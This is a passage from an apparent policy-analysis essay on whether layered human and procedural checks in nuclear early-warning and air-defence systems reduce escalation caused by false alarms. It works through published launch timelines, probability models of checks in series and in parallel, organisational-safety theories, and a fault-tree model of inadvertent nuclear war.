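# Does Institutional Design Reduce Escalation in Automated Military and Crisis-Response Systems? Evidence and Counterexamples

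## The question and the chain from warning to action

Early-warning systems use satellites, radars and computers to watch for attacks. Nuclear-armed states link these systems, through people and procedures, to forces that can respond within minutes. Air and missile defence works on a smaller scale, with a battery's computer classifying an approaching object and a crew deciding whether to shoot. In both cases, there are layers between the machine's output and the use of force. A layer is a person, group, device or rule that can stop, delay or pass on a warning or an order, such as an officer on shift, a second radar, a conference call, or a law that reserves the decision for a head of state. Institutional design here means choosing and arranging these layers.

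Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including steps that raise forces' readiness, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft. Escalation is miscalculated when it results from a false alarm, a technical fault or a misreading of the other side, and the actor would not have chosen it with correct information. The question is whether layers make miscalculated escalation less likely.

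Nobody can run the same crisis twice, once with a layer and once without it. If an officer dismisses a warning and no war follows, a historian can establish what the officer did, but not what would have happened if the officer had passed the warning on, because that depended on people further up the chain who never had to decide. The records are also thin. Bennett points out in *Historical Case Study* that states have strong reasons to hide close calls and the workings of their warning and launch procedures, so the public list gives only a lower bound on how many there have been. He does not expect case studies to produce precise estimates of nuclear risk.

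The outcome also hardly varies. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress ordered, reports that people correctly identified every past false missile warning before it reached a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. Good layers of checks would produce that record, but so would a run of alarms that were easy to recognize as false. Martin Hellman compares the problem to a coin that has come up tails on every toss. A toss that teetered on its edge before landing gives different evidence about the coin's weighting than one that dropped flat. Close calls are like the tosses that teetered, but somebody has to judge from incomplete records how close each one came to nuclear use.

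One approach is to ask smaller questions. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that questions about single components, such as whether a command network's communications work as intended, may be easier to answer than questions about the overall risk of war. It describes the event tree, a diagram that can start from an alarm and branch through the events that might follow, with each probability conditional on what came before. To draw such a tree, an analyst must first identify the steps from warning to action.

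### From sensor to weapon crew

The fullest public descriptions concern US nuclear forces, so most of the detail below is American. Other systems merge or skip steps.

**Sensor.** A warning satellite looks for the infrared heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile in flight. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground resemble a launch, so a detector sensitive enough to miss nothing will also pick up many harmless events. A low threshold leads to false alarms, which are warnings of an attack that is not happening, as when a large fire registers as a rocket plume. A high threshold leads to missed attacks, which are real attacks that the system fails to report or that a layer wrongly dismisses. Stealthy cruise missiles are the usual example,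 and Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, thinks that those fired from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. Dual phenomenology, the requirement that two sensors working on different physical principles both report an attack, reduces false alarms but requires waiting for the second sensor.

**Data processing.** Computers compare the signal with stored signatures, combine it with other data and display the result. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to merge early-warning data from several command centres. Processing can filter out a warning, but it can also amplify one, because a count of incoming missiles looks more certain than the unclear heat signal it is based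 on. A failed component can even create a warning with no outside signal. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one fault defeats several layers at once because they share data, equipment or assumptions. For example, a fault in a processor shared by several command posts can mislead all of them.

**Duty officers** are the first people in the chain. In Blair's reconstruction, the US warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat about four minutes after launch. They can dismiss the warning, telephone a radar site and lose time, or pass the warning up. Chambers and colleagues list human analysis as the first check against false alarms, and note that analysts weigh the international situation along with the data. That habit protects against error in quiet times, but during a crisis it probably makes analysts more likely to believe a false alarm, because an attack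 then seems plausible.

People also misjudge machines, trusting them too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer accepts a "high confidence" label without checking the raw signal that contradicts it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an analysis by a retired US Air Force general, links this danger particularly to crises, with their short deadlines, ambiguity and extreme stress. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative, as when an officer who has sat through forty false alarms dismisses the forty-first, which is real. A human layer can therefore add errors as well as remove them, and the balance depends on how good the machine is and what else the person can see.

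When the data look threatening or ambiguous, the command posts confer. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference, the first involving duty officers, the second more senior commanders, and the third all senior personnel, including the president. Chambers and colleagues note that a conference can either close the case as a false warning or call a higher-level conference. Participants at the second level also direct early steps to help forces survive. These steps make sense because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to get away, but an adversary who sees engines start may be unable to tell whether the aircraft are taking precautions or preparing to attack.

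Hart and Goldwater wanted the people who assess an attack to remain separate from the people who manage the response, because the two jobs involve different considerations and both must be done under extreme pressure. They found no one who disagreed, but admitted that almost nobody had formally studied the question. According to Blair, the separation has since weakened because US Strategic Command, which always briefs the president on nuclear response options, now plays a larger role in judging whether an attack is under way.

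**Political leader.** In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president needs no one's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Advisers are therefore a weak formal check. Blair adds that they stay silent unless the president asks for their views, and that some fail to join the call in time. The president can still halt the process by waiting. Chambers and colleagues argue that leaders go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, rather than moving straight from alarm to launch as commonly pictured, and that a nuclear order is possible but never the default.

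**Transmitted order.** Officers in the Pentagon's command centre use codes to check the president's identity, then format and send the order. The codes cannot establish whether the warning behind it was true. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's lawfulness to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. A relay post can also introduce errors, and Blair says he knows of an exercise in which one retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, describes a system in which the president cannot countermand the order after transmission, even if the alarm proves false.

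Weapon crews authenticate the launch order and then launch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that service members must carry out all legal launch orders. A missile crew generally has no independent view of the warning data, so it can catch a forged or garbled order much more easily than one based on a false warning.

In air defence the chain can shrink to a few people in one room, and the design question becomes how much control the crew has over the weapon. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, as when a missile battery displays a target and waits for a key press. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a ship's gun that engages incoming missiles unless the operator orders it to hold. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time, as with a sea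 mine that detonates when a passing ship matches its settings.

These labels describe who can block an action, but not how much that person understands. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends an assessment or action to a person who decides. It keeps a human in the loop even if that person approves every recommendation unread. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a human in the loop for nuclear command without defining the phrase, and reports that experts have little understanding of what "meaningful human control" would consist of.

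### The time available

An intercontinental missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One launched from a submarine near the coast may take half that. Blair, an analyst and former missile launch officer, estimated how the 30 minutes might be spent. The US government has not published a timeline to compare with his.

| Minutes after launch | Event in Blair's reconstruction |
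|---|---|
| 1 | Satellite detects the rocket plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | Strategic Command's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | President deliberates |
| 17–20 | President gives the order; the command centre checks identity and transmits |
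| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | First incoming warheads detonate |

The president gets roughly seven minutes, consistent with the estimate of under ten minutes that the Congressional Research Service attributes to some analysts. The briefing on response options comes before the ground radars have detected anything, so the president is already deliberating when data from this second kind of sensor arrives. If a submarine-launched missile arrived after 15 minutes, the same sequence would produce the order only after impact. If one layer takes longer, another has less time. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that AI meant to give the president more time could leave less by encouraging quicker decisions.

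The 30-minute limit applies only under launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. Chambers and colleagues explain that the pressure to launch early comes mostly from missiles in silos, which cannot move. Submarines on patrol would survive, and bombers can take off without going on to attack. A leader prepared to retaliate after impact has much longer to decide. According to Chambers and colleagues, successive US administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning for deterrence.

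According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of the option reply that a false alarm could start a war as long as the option exists, and that removing it would force a president to wait for better information. Its defenders answer that a president can already wait, that no one is likely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack, and that an adversary is easier to deter if it has to consider the possibility of a prompt response. Whether the layers can work within seven minutes therefore depends partly on force posture. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in slower crises.

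### Three outcomes to keep apart

Analysts commonly sort escalation by intent. Deliberate escalation is a step a leader takes knowing it raises the stakes, such as bombing a new class of target to force a concession. Escalation is inadvertent when a leader chooses an act but does not expect the adversary to see it as escalation, as when aircraft destroy a radar to protect themselves and the radar turns out to serve the adversary's nuclear warning network. Accidental escalation results from an act the leadership never intended, such as a missile launch caused by an electrical fault.

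A launch ordered on a false alarm does not fit this scheme well. Bennett groups false alerts with accidental and unauthorised use, but the leader who gives the order intends the launch. The term "miscalculated escalation" covers the case without settling whether the launch was accidental or deliberate. It also directs attention to checks on the information behind the order, which are the only safeguard against an authorised mistake, since locks and codes guard against unauthorised launches.

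Judging a layer also requires separating three things that can follow a warning. The first is a wrong assessment, in which the people responsible believe in an attack that is not happening, dismiss a real one, or misread its size or purpose. The second is a wrong action, in which forces act, or fail to act, in a way that correct information would have ruled out. The third is the adversary's response to that action, which may be a counterstrike, a protest or nothing.

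Any of these can occur without the others. An officer may believe a false alarm and still hold fire. Leaders may know that a nuclear weapon has gone off but misjudge what their response will do. Chambers and colleagues rate that kind of error during a real conflict as a greater risk than a massive launch in response to a nonexistent attack. They also count it as miscalculation when a president fails to act for lack of time or confidence and acting would have helped. An adversary may overlook a serious blunder or react sharply to a precaution. If a conference corrects a false assessment after bombers have started their engines, it prevents a launch, but starting the engines has already sent the adversary a signal.

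Different evidence bears on each outcome. Warning-system logs provide evidence about assessment because they show how often false alarms arise and where people stop them. They contain almost nothing about adversaries, who seldom learn of an alarm that led to no action. Accident investigations reconstruct both what a crew believed and what it did, but they take place only after something has gone wrong, so they don't count the alarms that similar crews caught. Case histories can follow one warning through several layers and sometimes draw on the other side's archives. The best sources on the adversary's response are records of what rivals told each other and how each reacted.

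In an experiment, a researcher can add or remove a layer and hold the rest of the scenario fixed, which is impossible with historical cases, but the participants know that nobody will die. War games add an opposing team that responds, and simulations with language models can repeat a crisis hundreds of times, though they directly measure only the models' behaviour. Shanahan judges that no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he calls exercises and war games "crucial, yet insufficient". Written rules show what a state requires of its officers, but only the other kinds of evidence can address whether officers would comply if they had four minutes to act.

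## What theory predicts about adding checks

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) model how layered checks affect an organisation's choice of projects. They assume that everyone who judges a proposal sometimes approves a bad one and sometimes rejects a good one. How often the organisation errs then depends on how it arranges its judges as well as on how skilled they are. In what they call a hierarchy, a proposal reaches the higher bureau only if the lower one approves it, so it needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, two firms judge separately and either can go ahead alone. Sah and Stiglitz liken the hierarchy to relays wired in series and the polyarchy to relays wired in parallel.

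A warning of attack can stand in for the proposal. If duty officers, a radar crew and a conference must all endorse a warning before a leader hears it, the three checks are in series. Let $p$ be the probability that one check passes a given warning. If $n$ checks are equally good and err independently, the warning gets through with probability

$$P_{\text{series}} = p^{n} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{parallel}} = 1-(1-p)^{n}$$

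Because $p$ is below one, adding a check in series makes every warning less likely to get through, including real ones, so there are fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Adding a check in parallel makes every warning more likely to get through and has the opposite effect on both errors. Sah and Stiglitz show that this holds wherever one draws the line between good and bad proposals, provided that the checks sometimes pass each kind.

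### Three checks in numbers

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that each of three independent checks passes a false alarm with probability 0.1 and a real attack with probability 0.95. If an alarm must pass all three, the probability of getting through is 0.1³ = 0.001 for a false alarm and 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 for a real attack. The chain stops 999 false alarms in 1,000 but misses about one real attack in seven.

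A leader needs to know the probability that an alarm is real after it has passed all three checks, and this depends on how rare attacks are. If one alert in a million is an attack, then among a million alerts, about 1,000 false alarms and an average of 0.857 real ones pass the checks. An alarm that passes therefore has about a 0.09% chance of being real. In a grave crisis, one alert in a hundred might be an attack. Of 10,000 alerts, 100 would then be real and 9,900 false, and about 86 of the real ones and 10 of the false ones would pass. An alarm that passes would then have about a 90% chance of being real.

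Analysts are therefore right in principle to weigh the international situation. But there is no record of nuclear missile attacks from which to estimate the one-in-a-hundred figure, and an error in it would change the answer. If the true share were one in ten thousand, the passed alarm would have an 8% chance of being real.

Each further check in series also stops fewer additional false alarms. A second check stops another 90 of every 1,000 false alarms but makes the system miss about 48 more of every 1,000 real attacks. A fourth stops only about one more false alarm per 1,000 but still makes the system miss another 43 attacks per 1,000.

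Requiring everyone to agree is only one possible rule. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study groups in which any $k$ of $n$ members can carry a decision. The probability of approval is

$$h(k,n)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

For the checks in the example, the formula gives the following results.

| Rule | False alarm gets through | Real attack gets through | Chance that a passed alarm is real, if 1 alert in 100 is an attack |
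|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9% |
| All three must agree | 0.001 | 0.857 | 90% |
| Any two of three | 0.028 | 0.993 | 26% |
| Any one of three | 0.271 | 0.9999 | 4% |

Adding checks makes missed attacks more common when every check has a veto, but not when agreement between any two of three checks is enough to confirm an attack. The two-of-three rule produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than a single check.

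The best rule depends on how much harm each error does and how common real warnings are. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one ratio, which here is the number of false warnings times the harm of passing one on, divided by the number of real warnings times the benefit of passing one on. A simple majority is best when the ratio equals one and each check is as likely to reject a real warning as to pass a false one. For the three checks in the example, their formula implies that unanimity is best once the ratio exceeds about 5. If one alert in a hundred is real, unanimity is therefore best unless missing a real attack is at least 20 times as harmful as acting on a false alarm. If one in a million is real, missing an attack would have to be about 200,000 times as harmful.

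By this arithmetic, a strict rule seems right for nuclear launch, because acting on a false alarm would start the war that the weapons exist to deter. A looser rule may suit a ship facing an incoming missile, because failing to fire could lose the ship, while firing at nothing wastes an interceptor. That changes if the object might be an airliner, because firing could then kill civilians.

The same algebra applies to weapons that fire unless somebody objects. Sah and Stiglitz point out that letting any one unit veto a project is equivalent to requiring every unit to approve it, as long as coordination takes no time or effort. Coordination in an air-defence battery does take effort, and it can fail. Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop systems can therefore have identical error rates on paper but fail in opposite directions when communication breaks down. A dead radio line prevents a shot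 if the crew must approve it, but lets the shot go if the system fires unless the crew objects.

Sah and Stiglitz mostly assume that a check passes on only a yes or a no. They note that if the lower bureau also sends up its observations, the higher bureau can base its decision on both sets, though this takes more communication. A conference told only "high confidence" has less information than one told that satellite data indicate a launch but radar data do not.

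Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common-cause failure, such as a corrupted data feed, carries a false alarm through all three. The probability of a false alarm getting through is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, fifty times the earlier figure. In the crisis where one alert in a hundred is real, the chance that an alarm that passes all three checks is real falls from 90% to about 15%.

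Adding more checks on the same feed hardly helps. The probability never drops below 0.05 however many there are, and each one adds missed attacks. If one of the three checks had its own data and caught the corrupted feed nine times in ten, the probability would fall to about 0.006. Dual phenomenology is meant to give sensors that kind of independence. It doesn't protect against a fault in the computer that merges the two feeds, or against everyone on shift being convinced that the enemy is about to strike.

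### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether organisations can control such failures. Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called some accidents "normal" because he thought the structure of certain systems made them inevitable.

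Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties that Charles Perrow blamed for accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving little time to intervene. In a system with both, small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Nuclear warning under a launch-on-warning posture seems to have both properties, since one computer can feed several command posts and the president has perhaps seven minutes to decide.

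Perrow was especially doubtful about redundancy. He argued that backup devices add parts, and therefore interactions, and encourage people to take risks. One of his examples is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed there as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that societies should not build systems of this type if their accidents would be catastrophic.

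Dulac and colleagues accept most of Perrow's diagnosis but reject his conclusion. They argue that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and that it is among the least effective. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system, and loosen the coupling so that there is time to notice an error. Applied to warning systems, this advice favours giving people longer to decide over adding another person to the decision.

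High-reliability researchers responded to Perrow by studying organisations that seemed to do dangerous work safely. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts observed aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and Karl Weick wrote about the cultures that make such work reliable. They attributed this reliability to four features. Leaders put safety and performance first, and everyone agrees on those goals. A shared culture lets people at the bottom make decisions within a centralised organisation. The organisation learns from accidents and near misses. It also relies heavily on redundancy, the remedy Perrow distrusted.

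The school's best-known fieldwork is *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts 1998), a study of aircraft carrier flight operations first published in 1987. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy. Rochlin and colleagues expected the crew to run everything by the book and were surprised by how adaptable it was from day to day. In the series model's terms, a flexible crew can move a decision to whoever has the best information, which a fixed chain of approvals cannot do.

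Such cultures can fail quickly. An article on high reliability in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) describes the submarine USS Greeneville's collision with a Japanese fishing boat. The sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required them to.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that the school refuted Perrow, because the organisations it studied lack the properties he described. Air traffic control is safe because designers deliberately decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert landings in bad weather, but in war it loses that slack and safe landings compete with other goals. Dulac and colleagues also object to Roberts's test for a high-reliability organisation,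 which asks how many times it could have failed catastrophically and didn't, because almost any surviving organisation would pass. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from within the field, adds that the original studies covered subunits, such as flight operations, that may not represent the whole organisation.

The carrier comparison has another weakness when applied to nuclear warning. Deck crews land aircraft constantly and find out at once whether they did it well. Warning crews get plenty of practice at dismissing false alarms but none at recognising a real nuclear attack, so experience can teach them to avoid mistaking a false alarm for an attack, but not to avoid dismissing a real one.

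In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both schools on the US nuclear arsenal. No accidental nuclear war had occurred, which seems at first to favour the high-reliability school, so he looked at near misses and asked whether backups had worked and whether the organisations had learned. Slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) list several of his cases. In one false warning around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, heard that a missile was heading for Florida. The other radars that should have checked the warning were not working, and nobody had told the operators that a satellite was due. It became clear that the warning was false only when the predicted moment of impact passed with no detonation.

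At Thule, Greenland, an extra check on the early-warning radar created a new way to produce a convincing false alarm. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near the radar so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken line. In 1968, one of these bombers crashed near the base. If it had hit the radar and its weapons had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the site and perhaps detected a detonation, as they would have expected in a Soviet first strike.

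Learning was also uneven. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Strategic Air Command "again rushed" to arm test missiles during the October 1973 alert, while a reconnaissance aircraft flew along the edge of Soviet airspace.

Sagan concluded that the military had been less successful than the public knew, but had shown "more success than we should have reasonably expected". He blamed the inherent limits of organisational safety rather than incompetence. His cases are stronger evidence against the claim that backups work as designed than against the claim that the whole system is safe, because something stopped every incident on his list. He also chose periods when trouble was likely, so his cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

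### How extra checks backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) argued in response, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways this could happen, and each has a counterpart in the chain from warning to action.

A new component can introduce a fault that disables all the others. In Sagan's example, a second aircraft engine protects against the failure of the first, but each added engine might also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, an added guard might be an insider working for the attackers, and a backup display or relay post in a warning network can introduce a false signal.

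People may also shirk when they know others are doing the same job. Psychologists have documented this among bystanders to emergencies, who are less likely to act when others are present. A satellite analyst may pass a doubtful signal upward, expecting the radar crew to catch any mistake, and the radar crew may trust the signal more because the analyst passed it.

Sah and Stiglitz reach a similar prediction without assuming any laziness. In their model, judges in a hierarchy set a lower bar than judges in a polyarchy because somebody will recheck whatever the lower bureau approves. The lower bar also lets more good proposals through, so it is reasonable for the system as a whole. But a designer who adds a check cannot expect the old ones to stay as strict. If adding a fourth check leads all four to pass false alarms with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the chain lets through 0.0016 of them,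 compared with 0.001 for three strict checks.

The last way Sagan says added checks can backfire is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. A government that trusts its warning system may keep more missiles ready to fire, or fly patrols closer to an adversary's border. The checks could then stop a larger share of errors while the government creates more opportunities for them. This effect is particularly hard to study from a warning centre's records because the riskier behaviour happens elsewhere.

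Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these arguments show what might happen but offer little evidence of whether it does. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. If the guards' chances of success are independent, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there until the force is very large.

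Bunn found no public data favouring one curve over another. He also listed ways a larger force can help. Guards who expect to be overwhelmed say they would probably run, and having more colleagues gives them a reason to stay. A larger force can also require that nobody handles a critical task alone, which limits what an insider can do. When three attackers come, one traitor is a disaster in a force of five guards but only a nuisance in a force of twenty. Bunn proposed measuring these effects in exercises where mock attackers raid a site with harmless weapons, although guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

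Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three routes on a computer. Managers in the model hire guards whenever security falls short of their target. The number of infiltrators depends on the size of the force and on how far it has outgrown the capacity to supervise it. Security improves at first but declines before it reaches the target, and the managers respond by hiring more guards. In the model, shirking makes the system less efficient and worsens infiltration. Overcompensation alone does not reverse the improvement in security, but it leaves the system more exposed to infiltration.

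This shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not that real guard forces behave this way. The reversal also depends on Ghaffarzadegan's explicit assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. An organisation that expanded supervision along with its guard force could avoid the reversal. Similarly, a new layer in a warning system needs people who check whether it is still independent and still works.

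### The always/never dilemma

Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate order arrives, even after a devastating first strike, and never to go off by accident or without authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. A lock or an extra approval helps prevent accidental or unauthorised use, but it can also block a legitimate order. In the worked example, three checks in series reject one real warning in seven, which few military planners would accept. Loosening each check would reject fewer real warnings but let more false alarms through.

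Time pressure makes the conflict worse, because a check that gives the right answer too late counts as a missed attack. In Blair's timeline, a missile from a nearby submarine lands before the order goes out. The chain's success rate against such a missile is therefore zero, however good its members are, unless the forces survive to retaliate afterwards.

A state that fears such an attack has a reason to delegate. If only the head of state can authorise a launch, an adversary might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one person or cutting one communication link. Giving commanders authority in advance, perhaps at the start of a crisis, removes that hope. It also turns a chain in series into one in parallel, because any one commander can now begin a launch. If ten commanders each have a probability of 0.001 of firing wrongly during a crisis, the probability that at least one does is about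 1%. A slow and careful approval process in the capital could therefore lead a state to loosen control in the field.

A state can hand the authority to a machine for similar reasons, as Russia's semi-automatic Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, illustrates. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), summarising a RAND paper by the risk analyst Anthony Barrett, lists recommendations that apply the same logic to US policy. These are that the United States consider not developing weapons that seem designed to disrupt Russian command and control, and that it do what it can to make Russia less likely to activate Dead Hand.

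The delegation argument is plausible but incomplete, because a state with submarines that would survive a first strike has less reason to hurry and can arrange successors to the leader without giving up control over when a launch happens. Only historical evidence can show whether slow approval has caused delegation or whether states that expected a surprise attack would have delegated anyway.

### A model of nuclear war by false alarm

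*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the most complete attempt to quantify these ideas. It defines inadvertent nuclear war as a case where the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. This is the most extreme form of miscalculated escalation, and it is narrower than the usual meaning of inadvertent escalation.

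They use a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works back through the events that would have to combine to cause it. Three kinds of false indication can start the process: an alarm serious enough for the second level of conference, a first-level alarm that nobody resolves in time during a crisis, and a terrorist nuclear explosion that resembles an attack by the other country. Safeguards then have to fail in turn. Officials must promote the alarm to the highest level of conference, and a leader must decide to launch. If $x_i$ is the yearly rate of one kind of false indication and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that safeguard $j$ fails to stop it, the yearly rate of launches is

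$$x=\sum_i x_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

The product is the series formula with a different probability for each check. The probability of at least one launch in a year is $1-e^{-x}$.

In the model, decision time matters because leaders may reach their deadline before a first-level alarm is resolved. If an alarm takes an average of $y$ minutes to resolve and leaders have $w$ minutes to decide, the probability that it is still unresolved at the deadline is $e^{-w/y}$. The model's most likely value for $y$ is 3.5 minutes. Under the model's crisis assumptions, an apparent attack on the United States by land-based missiles leaves about 20 minutes, so about 0.3% of alarms would be unresolved at the deadline. An apparent attack from a nearby submarine leaves about 3 minutes, which raises the share to about 40%. For Russia, an apparent submarine attack leaves practically no time, so almost every such alarm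 would be unresolved.

Barrett and colleagues, in *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), list many of the inputs. Few of them rest on measurement.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year at the first two levels | Sampled from counts for 1977–1983 | US records, assumed to apply to Russia and to later decades |
| Average time to resolve a first-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
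| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years, depending on which count |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches on a top-level false alarm in calm times | One in three on average | A single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same during a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | No cases |
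| Chance that an alarm points to land-based missiles and not submarines | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Both countries can operate submarines near each other |
| Three probabilities about terrorist attacks | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | "Somewhat arbitrary", in the modellers' words |

The leader's decision is the final check, and the modellers have almost no data on it. They start by treating every probability of launch as equally likely, then update on the historical cases. The average probability of launch is one half with no cases, and falls to one third after one case in which a leader held back. With so little data, these numbers reflect the statistical method rather than how presidents think.

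Across 10,000 samples from the input ranges, the model gives an average annual probability of 2% and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Crises therefore account for roughly half of the average risk, even though the inputs imply that they occupy only about 0.16% of the time, or about 14 hours in an average year.

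Part of the reason is that the standard of proof drops in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's earlier account of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and indications of an attack from any two were enough for high confidence. In calm times intelligence points away from an attack, so both types of sensor must report one. In a crisis intelligence may already point towards an attack, and then a report from either type is enough. With the error rates of the worked example, this change from a series rule to a parallel one raises the probability of a false high-confidence report from 0.01 to 0.19, with the same number of sensors. Blair also reported that concern about sabotage was serious enough that an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis would count as a sign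 of attack.

Barrett and colleagues tested two remedies. One keeps missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which gives leaders more time. The other takes forces off alert half the time, at moments the adversary cannot detect. Neither remedy adds a check. The table gives the median annual probability of war.

| Measure | Now | One country acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines kept away, launch possible at any time | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
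| Submarines kept away, launch possible only in a crisis | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Half-time alert, launch possible at any time | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Half-time alert, launch possible only in a crisis | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The half-time result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a launch is impossible while forces are off alert, so halving the time on alert has to halve the risk. The submarine result is more informative because it depends on whether an alarm is resolved before the deadline. It still requires each country to believe that the other's submarines have moved, and a country could exploit that belief to launch a surprise attack from close range.

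The model is less useful for judging better sensors. It uses the number of second-level alarms that officials did not promote to estimate the chance that they will promote one. A system with fewer false alarms provides less evidence that its safeguards work, so the model estimates a higher chance of promotion, which offsets part of the benefit. Barrett and colleagues report this effect, but it comes from the estimation method and is no reason to think that fewer false alarms would not help.

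The absence of war also does little to confirm the estimates. Thirty-seven years without an inadvertent launch rule out only annual probabilities above about 8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Hellman's estimate of around 1% a year is close to the model's median but gives it only weak support, because the estimate covers nuclear war from all causes and rests partly on the same crisis history.

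Barrett and colleagues ask readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to any single output. Some of the model's inputs, including the chance of a terrorist attack, are probably too high, but it omits many ways the system could fail. It also treats crises and false alarms as unrelated unless the tree links them, although a crisis might produce more of the unusual activity that sets off sensors. Its most reliable inputs are the false-alarm counts, which end in 1983 because NORAD has released no comparable figures since the mid-1980s.

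## The record of the US missile warning system, 1979–1980

Published figures show how many warnings reached each level of the US missile warning system from January 1979 to June 1980. They come from an investigation by Senators Hart and Goldwater, which the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee requested after newspapers reported a series of false alarms. Analysts can use the figures to estimate the share of warnings that passed from one level to the next, which theoretical models have to assume. Readers can also check the senators' account against memos, since declassified, that officials wrote within days of the alarms, several of them for President Carter.

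### Two kinds of data and four command posts

Warnings went to four command posts: NORAD's in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado; Strategic Air Command's in Nebraska; the Pentagon's; and the Pentagon's alternate in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater call dual phenomenology a "fundamental and critical design feature." After the first satellite report, radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes and missiles launched from Soviet territory several minutes later.

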